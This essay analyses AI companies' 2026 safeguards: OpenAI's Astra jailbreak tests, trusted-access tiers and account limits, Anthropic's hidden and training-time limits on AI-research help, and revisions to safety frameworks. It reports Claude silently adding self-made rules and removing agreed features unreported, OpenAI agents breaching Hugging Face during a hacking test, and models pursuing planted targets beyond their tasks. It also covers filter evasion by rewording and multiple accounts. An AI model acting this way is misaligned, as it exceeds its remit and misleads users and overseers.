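OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. One reason was an incident over the summer involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents compromised a third party's systems while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some for Astra, to isolate its networks and expand monitoring. It kept certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

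No malicious user had asked for the attack, so better refusals alone would not have been enough. OpenAI trained Astra to stay within its assigned task and tested this by planting tempting targets around very difficult hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI also added a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. The monitor can pause or end a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. This makes refusals harder to count, because when a task stops halfway, the cause may be suspicion of the user or of the model. Only stops caused by suspicion of the user are evidence of what OpenAI lets people ask for.

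### What the 59% and 91.5% figures measure

OpenAI's main evidence for stronger refusals is a test using cybersecurity jailbreaks, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 95% confidence intervals are 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The width of the intervals suggests the test used a few hundred prompts.

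Other AI models wrote the prompts, with instructions to get past the refusals of GPT models. OpenAI says the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models, which puts Sol at a disadvantage. The effect may be large, since Sol refused only 5.8% of high-risk biology prompts produced in the same way, while Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores do not represent how those models behave on real traffic.

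Astra had a further advantage because half of the prompts came from attackers that OpenAI had also used to generate training data. The other half came from an attacker that Astra had not trained against. Even if Astra refused every prompt in the familiar half, it must have refused 83% of the unfamiliar half to reach 91.5% overall. So most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks, at least those of this general type.

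The improvement is useful but limited against an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the attacker would need about 2.4 tries on average to get an answer from Sol (1 ÷ 0.41) and about 12 from Astra (1 ÷ 0.085).

OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that surround each model in normal use. Sol scored 59% on its own refusals, barely better than GPT-5.5's 57% on the same prompts. Most of the tightening in July came from the classifiers, so a real attacker had a much harder time with Sol than one would expect from its test score. The practical difference between Sol and Astra is therefore probably smaller than the 32.5-point gap in their scores. On ordinary chat requests about cybersecurity, Astra followed OpenAI's safety policy slightly less well than Sol, with an average score of 0.970 compared with 0.983.

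OpenAI gives no matching figure for how often the models refused harmless cybersecurity requests, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gain came from recognising attacks and how much from refusing more of everything. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model of the same generation, refused 87.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, more than the larger GPT-6 Sol (79.8%). But OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

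For biology, OpenAI did report both kinds of error. Astra handled 99.8% of the most dangerous requests safely, up from 94.3% for Sol, but mistaken refusals of harmless ones doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. Mistaken refusals may also have increased in cybersecurity. OpenAI's overall results show fewer needless refusals, but they cover every subject, so refusals could still have increased in one. Before launch, OpenAI told users to expect "more friction than we ultimately intend" from Astra's safeguards.

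### More help for vetted users

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme for defenders on the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out. OpenAI reasoned that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" looks the same whether it comes from the software's owner or a thief, but that knowing who is asking might help tell them apart. OpenAI also wanted defenders to adopt these tools before similar models became widely available, and committed $10 million in free usage to support them.

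At first the programme made little difference to most users, because anyone logged in to GPT-5.3-Codex could use its advanced hacking capabilities by default, subject to monitoring. Only people who used them often had to verify their identity. Membership became more valuable as OpenAI restricted the public models, and from GPT-5.5 onwards it was the only approved way to get help with large-scale vulnerability research.

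By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had divided access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* describes Daybreak Blue as giving approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters that run outside the model, although the model itself still refuses some requests. Daybreak Red, which is for more advanced work, including writing exploits, goes beyond removing filters and offers models that OpenAI has trained for that work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a system card for GPT-6 Cyber, so the company has continued the line.

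OpenAI measured how often the public and Daybreak Blue versions completed two kinds of security work:

| Task | Sol, public | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, public | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The gap between public and Daybreak Blue users grew from Sol to Astra on both tasks. The changes for the public are small and could be noise, and Astra's better results under Daybreak Blue may partly reflect its greater skill. But the gap within each model is far too large for noise or skill to explain. A threat model based on what the public version of Astra will do would badly underestimate an attacker who had taken over a Daybreak Blue account.

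OpenAI has tried to make that harder. Individual Daybreak Blue members who don't turn on extra account security get only standard access. Even a stolen account would not unlock everything, since Astra under Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced hacking tasks. OpenAI also gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity features before extending them to Daybreak Blue.

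### Limits that depend on the account

Trusted access loosens the limits for users OpenAI has reason to trust. With Astra, OpenAI also tightened the limits for accounts it has flagged as suspicious. The stricter refusal boundary for these accounts rules out most of the dual-use cybersecurity help that other users can get.

GPT-5.3-Codex users could collect strikes, and OpenAI could restrict or ban their accounts. By GPT-5.5, OpenAI could also apply stricter blocking to an account through filters outside the model. Astra's training extended this stricter treatment to the model's own refusals, which should still work if an attacker gets past the filters.

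An account whose suspicious activity passes a threshold goes to a more thorough automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then watch it more closely, apply the stricter boundary, invite the user to apply for trusted access, remove advanced features, or suspend the account. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds, which differ between products and change over time. Businesses that serve many people through one account can attach an identifier to each person's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the rest.

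A good argument for this approach is that an account's history is evidence of how likely its requests are to be harmful. Suppose blocking is worthwhile when more than 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful. If 1 in 10,000 dual-use requests from ordinary accounts is harmful, but 1 in 50 from flagged accounts is, OpenAI should answer these requests from ordinary accounts and refuse the same requests from flagged ones, which it couldn't do with a single boundary for all accounts.

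It also suits campaigns of many harmless-looking steps, which OpenAI treats as the main danger. For high-risk users, OpenAI now gives its monitors more context.

But counting suspicious requests can penalise people for doing a lot of security work. If a monitor wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate requests, a professional who sent 500 a month would collect 10 flags. An attacker who sent 50 and had 20% of them flagged would also collect 10. OpenAI says it considers apparent intent as well as volume. Trusted access also lets the professional avoid the penalty, but only after they have applied and been accepted.

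A patient attacker can also start again with a new account. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it listed the return of banned users under new identities as a remaining risk, and its threat model for Astra includes attackers who spread their work across several accounts. Each new account starts with the standard boundary and keeps it until OpenAI notices something suspicious. If that takes 20 flagged requests, someone with ten unconnected accounts can make nearly 200 before the last one moves to the stricter boundary. The system's ability to slow such an attacker depends less on Astra's refusals than on how hard it is to open more accounts and how well OpenAI can link them.

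## Anthropic's limits on help with AI research

When Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity filters divert a request, the user gets a notice. Anthropic's first limit on requests about building advanced AI models was invisible to users. Anthropic made it visible within days, and five months later added a different kind of limit, trained into the model itself.

| Date (2026) | Model | How the limit works | What the user gets |
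|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The system detects certain requests and weakens the model's answers | An answer that looks normal |
| Announced 10 June | Fable 5 | A classifier diverts the same kind of request | A notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, or a refusal with a reason |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Training holds some skills at about the level of Claude Opus 5.5 | An answer from a model with less skill in those subjects |

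### The hidden limit

Anthropic disclosed the first version of the limit in Fable 5's 319-page system card. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* reproduces the passage. The limit applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many processors, and the design of AI chips. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not fall back to another model.

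Anthropic named three ways of weakening the answers. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it runs, which pushes its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which a developer could switch on for only some requests. With any of these methods, the user still gets an answer from a version of Fable 5, but one made worse at the task.

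Anthropic said it set the limits because Fable 5 might speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. It said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original wording quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The share of traffic affected within those organisations could be much larger. If all of the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Claude as much as the average organisation, the limit would weaken the answers to 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they used it ten times as much,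 the figure would be 3%.

### Why hide a filter?

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. A spokesperson told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Fortune reported that, from that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and programs using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

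The trade-off is between openness and precision. When a block is visible, users know immediately that a particular wording has failed. If one rewording in 20 gets past a narrow filter, a determined user can probably find one in an afternoon. The developer then needs a wide safety margin, as with the cybersecurity filters, and so blocks more harmless work. When the limit is hidden, the user learns much less from each attempt. A poor answer might mean that the filter caught the request, or only that the problem was hard. Finding out could take days of training a model, so the filter can stay narrow.

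In an invented example, a hidden filter affects 0.03% of requests, or 300 in a million. If a visible filter had to cover three times as many, it would affect 900, and most of the extra 600 would be harmless. Anthropic's revised description of the safeguard includes no new traffic estimate, so it is unknown how many more requests are affected by making it visible.

I doubt this advantage would have lasted, though, given who the filter was for.

 

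AI developers are better than almost anyone at measuring models, and Anthropic had disclosed the limit in the system card. A rival laboratory could run the same tasks on Fable 5 and another model and compare the results, but a graduate student whose harmless request was caught by mistake probably wouldn't run that comparison.

Hiding the filter also makes each mistake more harmful. A researcher who sees no notice may build on a bad answer instead of switching to another model. A hidden filter that makes a third as many mistakes as a visible one still leaves harmless users worse off if each mistake does more than three times the damage.

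### The case against Anthropic

Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to program two training methods, one old and one new, and the filter flags only the request for the new one. The new method then performs badly because its code is bad, and the researcher reports that the idea doesn't work. Silent weakening can corrupt research in this way without anyone making an error that a reviewer could find.

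Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, told followers that losing access "in an under the table fashion is appalling" and called Anthropic anti-science. Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to run the visible biology and cybersecurity filters, and described the AI-research limit as the damaging part.

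Other critics thought the limit served Anthropic's business. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. A heading in the system card lends this view some support by calling the measures "competitive use safeguards". But the stated safety concern is also about competitors, so any limit that addressed it would hold rivals back. Either motive would lead to much the same filter, so its design doesn't show which mattered more.

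Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research. Howard proposed instead that the leading laboratory agree not to use its top model for that work, and that everyone else have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That holds only until others catch up, because a laboratory slightly behind could use the leader's model to overtake it and advance the frontier again. Howard's criticism of Anthropic is stronger than the proposed remedy, because a limit that binds only outsiders does not slow the company that is ahead.

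Anthropic replied that the filter was narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that it would also weaken help with the AI side of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Neither side published a count of the harmless requests the filter affected.

Anthropic apologized for hiding the restriction but kept it in place. Mowshowitz thought that was about right. In his view, Anthropic had legitimate reasons, perhaps partly competitive, to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, but hiding the limit was a serious mistake. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

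### Limits built in by training

Anthropic limited Fable 5.2's skills as well as its answers. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the launch announcement, in which Anthropic said it had taken steps during training to limit the research skills that could most directly accelerate AI development. These include improving the architecture of language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on AI chips. In such areas, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 perform at about the level of Opus 5.5.

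Anthropic said it made sure the changes did not affect agentic coding, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research, and that it does not alter these abilities while serving the model. It also kept some visible filters, so requests on a small set of topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, fall back to Opus 5.

A limit in training is harder to get around than a filter. A jailbreak can't recover a skill that the model never learned, and trusted access doesn't restore it either, because Mythos 5.2 has the same weights. But Anthropic can't exempt harmless users or reverse the limit quickly. The public also can't easily check that neighbouring skills are unharmed, since there is no public version of Fable 5.2 trained without the limit. If Anthropic's own researchers use the same weights, the change also partly answers Howard, though a company can always keep a differently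 trained version.

Anthropic's view of the risk had changed over the autumn. On 1 September, it still rated the risk from automated AI research as low and considered its models' effect on the pace of its research in line with existing trends. The same month, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that developers must slow down. In early November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

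Those figures come from 杨 (2026), *Anthropic承认限制直接加速AI开发的能力*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. The report also describes a dispute over how much evidence Anthropic had removed from its public risk report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts as a way to protect commercially sensitive information and avoid showing other developers how to speed up. In that case, at least, Anthropic openly gave both a business motive and a safety motive. 杨 adds that it's impossible to tell from the launch announcement alone whether the training limits work.

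### The complaints of November

On 24 November, the developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models would try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Edwin Wee Arbus of Anthropic replied the next day that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when serving them, but had limited some skills, such as kernel work, when training Fable 5.2. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports the exchange. Many readers learned of the training limits this way, although Anthropic had announced them two weeks earlier.

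In a later complaint, described in KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), a developer known as Astropulse compared a model trained for 24,000 steps under Claude's supervision with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. Astropulse also had Gemini audit other projects, and Gemini reported "active decisions" to slow down the developer's tools. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating service, also complained that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. That case has little to do with AI research, and a limit on kernel work wouldn't explain it.

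On 27 November Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. Arbus wrote that some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. Users can ask Claude to review and remove such rules, and Anthropic is trying to reduce the problem in future models. This explanation fits Kozloski's account, in which Claude apparently agreed to a feature, later removed it under a rule of its own, and didn't report the removal. The explanation may be accurate, but the user still gets work that Claude changed without telling them.

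These reports are anecdotal. Astropulse's comparison involved one project, and a single pair of training runs can differ for many reasons. An audit by a second AI model is an opinion about the code. A model's admission of guilt is even weaker evidence because, as Breunig notes, models will usually apologise to an angry user even for good work. Breunig had seen no full records or repeatable experiments behind the claims. In Breunig's own research, Claude changed several variables between runs without saying so, but GPT and GLM models did similar things, and written instructions to change one variable at a time largely fixed the problem.

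Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)* ranks the model first of 74 on a general index, but Breunig cites a benchmark of AI development on which it does worse than the Chinese model GLM-5.3. The announced training limits would produce this pattern. According to Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. If so, giving up early could account for some of the complaints, and it would look much the same to users whatever the cause.

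Anthropic's denial would have been more convincing without the events of June. Fable 5 had hidden limits for only about two days, but in November people were still sharing screenshots of the outdated system card as if it described the current model.

### What a tester can detect

A tester can identify a visible block from a single request and count blocks from the notices or the API's refusal reasons. A hidden limit gives no notice or refusal reason, only answers that are worse than they might have been. Random sampling is unlikely to find it. If the limit affects 0.03% of traffic, 1,000 ordinary requests have only a 26% chance of including an affected answer (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰).

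Even a tester who concentrates on the right subject would need about 390 tasks for each version of the model to reliably detect a fall in success from 60% to 50%. They would also need a version without the limit, which the developer may never release.

Comparing subjects can partly make up for that. If Fable 5.2 clearly beats Opus 5.5 at ordinary programming but only matches it at kernel work, something has probably held back its kernel skills. To find out whether that happened in training or while the model was answering, the tester could disguise a kernel problem as ordinary mathematics. A filter that responds to the subject might miss the disguised version, and the answers would then improve. A skill limited in training should stay weak under either wording. The test can fail if the disguise makes the problem harder or the filter still detects the subject, so a lack of improvement wouldn't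 rule out a filter.

A tester who doesn't suspect a limit will record all of this as lack of ability. That is correct if the skill was limited in training, since an attacker who gets past every filter still won't find it. But it is a dangerous mistake if a hidden limit is applied while the model is answering, because the full ability is still in the weights, available to anyone who steals them or finds a wording that the filter misses.

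## Changes to the companies' written safety thresholds

Developers can change filters and trained refusals from one month to the next. Safety frameworks should be more stable, because they specify in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards such a model must have. Anthropic (2026) describes these rules as if-then commitments. Anthropic followed one as a precaution when it added a biology filter to Claude Opus 4. Threat modellers can treat the safeguards such a rule requires as the minimum an attacker will face.

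A company's safety threshold can change even if the model stays the same. The company can rewrite its framework, make its safeguards depend on what rivals do, or decide for itself what an unclear passage means.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This wording implied that the company would stop if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Anthropic removed it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

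Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two lists of safeguards for each threshold. The first is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second is what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low, which Anthropic does not commit to doing alone.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Implied pause | Delay promised only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
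| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher safety level | Recommended for the industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds, the lower being a model that can replace an entry-level researcher | One threshold, a model that can fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

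Anthropic kept its existing protections, including its commitment that classifiers for known biological and chemical weapons will be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This sets a useful minimum for how hard the filter is to defeat, but doesn't fix which subjects it blocks. Anthropic could therefore narrow Fable 5's biology filter in August without breaking the commitment, as long as the new filter resisted jailbreaks as well as the first classifiers did.

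None of the policy's thresholds covers hacking. Version 2.2 had listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment, and version 3.0 dropped the reference. The policy therefore set no specific minimum for the cybersecurity filters that Anthropic tightened in July and loosened in September. Anthropic does rate its models for cyber risk, presumably under its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements.

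### Was the promise worth keeping?

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

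Some of the stricter safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would defeat their purpose.

The main argument for dropping the pause was that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

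Williams and Freund give another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold. Declaring it could force the company to pay for very expensive safeguards or pause. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published the analysis, but the views are Williams and Freund's own.

They first reacted negatively to the rewrite because they thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a believable warning because it was costly, and it might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report that finds the risk too high but defends releasing the model anyway is much easier to ignore. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

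Some critics felt misled. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards, but many people took the pause commitment as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

Williams and Freund eventually supported the change because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. That is a good argument against an unconditional pause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic made so few other firm commitments. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for the published safety goals, and board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could do either without falling far behind a less careful rival.

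Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models nine months after dropping its promise to pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company did this so that safety and security measures could keep up. A voluntary pause protects people as well as a promised one while it lasts, but Anthropic can end this one whenever it likes, and outsiders can't predict when the next will start.

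### Four revisions in just over four months

| Version | In effect from (2026) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Redefines the AI-research threshold, and makes explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in governing Anthropic, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
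| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Makes the AI-research threshold harder to meet, requires Anthropic to disclose redactions in Risk Reports, and guarantees unredacted copies to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic (2026) described the April changes to the text as minor, and version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight. But Anthropic also changed the criteria for crossing two of the thresholds.

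In May, Anthropic raised the ability a model needs to cross its threshold for new weapons and lowered the harm the threshold requires. Under the February wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a team with experts and moderate resources make weapons that might do far more damage than COVID-19. Under the May wording, which is the CB-2 test Anthropic later applied to Fable 5, a model must be able to replace scarce specialists, and damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough.

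Fable 5's underlying model did not meet the new threshold, but Anthropic thinks it could significantly help well-resourced attackers if unfiltered. That assessment is close to the February wording of the threshold, which the model might therefore have crossed if the weapons in question were destructive enough.

The rewrite probably made little difference to users. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to a wider range of biology and chemistry when a model crosses this threshold, but the broad filter on Fable 5 already did something similar. The rewrite had a larger effect on the public record, because a finding that a model is "below the threshold" in June can't be compared directly with the same finding in March, when Anthropic was applying a different test.

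### The moving threshold for AI research

Anthropic has changed the threshold for AI research more often. Under version 2.2, if a model could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold.

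The timing looks bad, although Anthropic kept examining the risk. It published a report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6 with the February announcement, and its Risk Reports also cover sabotage. But it no longer had to make the documented case when a model reached that level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the earlier threshold with one based on doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic explained in version 3.1 that this meant doubling progress itself, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose a company normally uses 3 times as much computing power each year and makes its training methods 3 times as efficient, a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the company would double its pace by achieving that gain in one year.

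It was still difficult to choose a baseline for the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic used the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. In July, it added a second baseline, the fastest sustained pace it had seen before AI contributed much.

Suppose a company's models improved by 10 points a year at their fastest, before AI helped with the research. The easy improvements then ran out, so the company would now manage only 5 points a year without AI, but with AI it manages 10. This pace meets the April test for doubling because it is twice what the company would achieve without AI, but it fails the July test because it is no faster than the old record.

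Anthropic changed the threshold because it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not good evidence of that. This is sensible, but the company in the example depends on AI for half its progress, and a framework might reasonably require some safeguards at that point too. Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be worth adding.

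On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed.

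Outsiders had already questioned whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, just under the required 2, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, read METR's wider findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

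Readers can't settle the question themselves because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The announcement gives some support to the argument about incentives. Anthropic declared the threshold met before its current models had clearly met it, when doing so committed it to security research, better records of its own AI development and more testing, but not to a pause. But a company selling shares has to disclose important risks, so Anthropic may have made the announcement for legal reasons, whatever its safety policy required.

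### When a rival moves first

Anthropic's policy has always allowed for competitors, but the conditions have changed, as Williams and Freund describe in a footnote. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, it widened this to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in which case Anthropic would also have argued for government action.

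Since February 2026, Anthropic has started from a lower level of commitment and promised to do more in certain situations. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has three such promises:

- If Anthropic has a model past the AI-research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
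- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The promises to delay will rarely apply. Anthropic would need good evidence about its rivals' unreleased models or private safety work, which it admits it will often lack. Neither promise covers the situation where several developers are close together and have uneven safeguards, which is probably the most likely one.

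OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risk has actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

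These clauses rely on an argument about marginal risk, the extra risk that one company's model adds when attackers can get similar help elsewhere. To test this argument, suppose that 100 attackers seek help from two companies with equally capable models, with 60 trying company A first and 40 trying company B first. A filter blocks 90% of the attackers who encounter it, and 80% of those blocked then try the other company.

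| Filters in place | Attackers who get help |
|---|---|
| Both companies | 17 |
| Company B only | 93 |
| Company A only | 89 |
| Neither | 100 |

If A drops its filter first, 76 more attackers get help. If B then drops its own, only 7 more do. B can truthfully say that its decision hardly matters, but only because A has already dropped its filter. Once both filters are gone, A can make the same argument against restoring its own, since doing so would stop only 11 attackers, although the two companies together would stop 83.

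So a company can reasonably use marginal risk to make its own decision, but it is a poor basis for rules covering the whole industry. OpenAI's conditions help somewhat, because the company can't copy a careless rival without saying so. But B's decision in the example might still meet the condition that it not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it is easy to stay more protective than a rival with no safeguards.

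The argument for lowering safeguards in response to a rival is stronger when the rival has released open weights, because attackers can keep copies and use them even if the rival later changes its policy. If the rival instead runs a service with lax filters, it could tighten them next month, leaving the company that loosened its own safeguards as the easier source of help for attackers. A clause that allows a company to lower its safeguards should therefore specify when it must restore them.

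Anthropic's policy sets a stricter process for such decisions. If marginal risk is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which must explain how the comparison with competitors affected the decision.

Rivals can also influence safeguards without any such clause, as they did in Anthropic's July rule on searching for vulnerabilities.

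### Who decides what an unclear rule means?

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions). The group argued that the model's High rating for cybersecurity required those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant those safeguards to apply only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work alone on long tasks. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and the model's failure in Irregular's long attack scenarios is consistent with that result. Even so, OpenAI should have clarified the rule before it needed to apply it, because a rule gives outsiders little assurance if the company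 decides what it means while releasing a model.

A dispute in July concerned whether an unreleased OpenAI model had already met the framework's definition of Critical. This matters for an unreleased model because OpenAI requires safeguards for High capability before deployment, but requires safeguards for Critical capability during development too.

People can agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether the model is Critical. One part of the definition refers to "many" hardened, critical systems without giving a number. Another covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets, but people have to judge which attacks are new and which targets are hardened. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face. One company is not "many", and whether the breach meets the other part depends on how well defended those systems were and how original the attack was.

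OpenAI was more cautious with Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, although its experts had described successful attacks on only two hardened systems. It had read the framework narrowly in February, and its broader reading in September meant more safeguards.

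Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that, between those two announcements, OpenAI disclosed it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Clearer definitions would help, but a company has a conflict of interest when it rewrites a threshold that one of its models is close to. Outsiders can guard against this by judging each model against both the new text and the text in force when the company assessed it.

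Anthropic's November announcement leaves a similar gap. Its policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the AI-research threshold. But Anthropic says it met that threshold because of models it expects to build. It isn't clear whether any existing model has crossed it, so Anthropic could reasonably conclude either that the requirement applies or that it doesn't.

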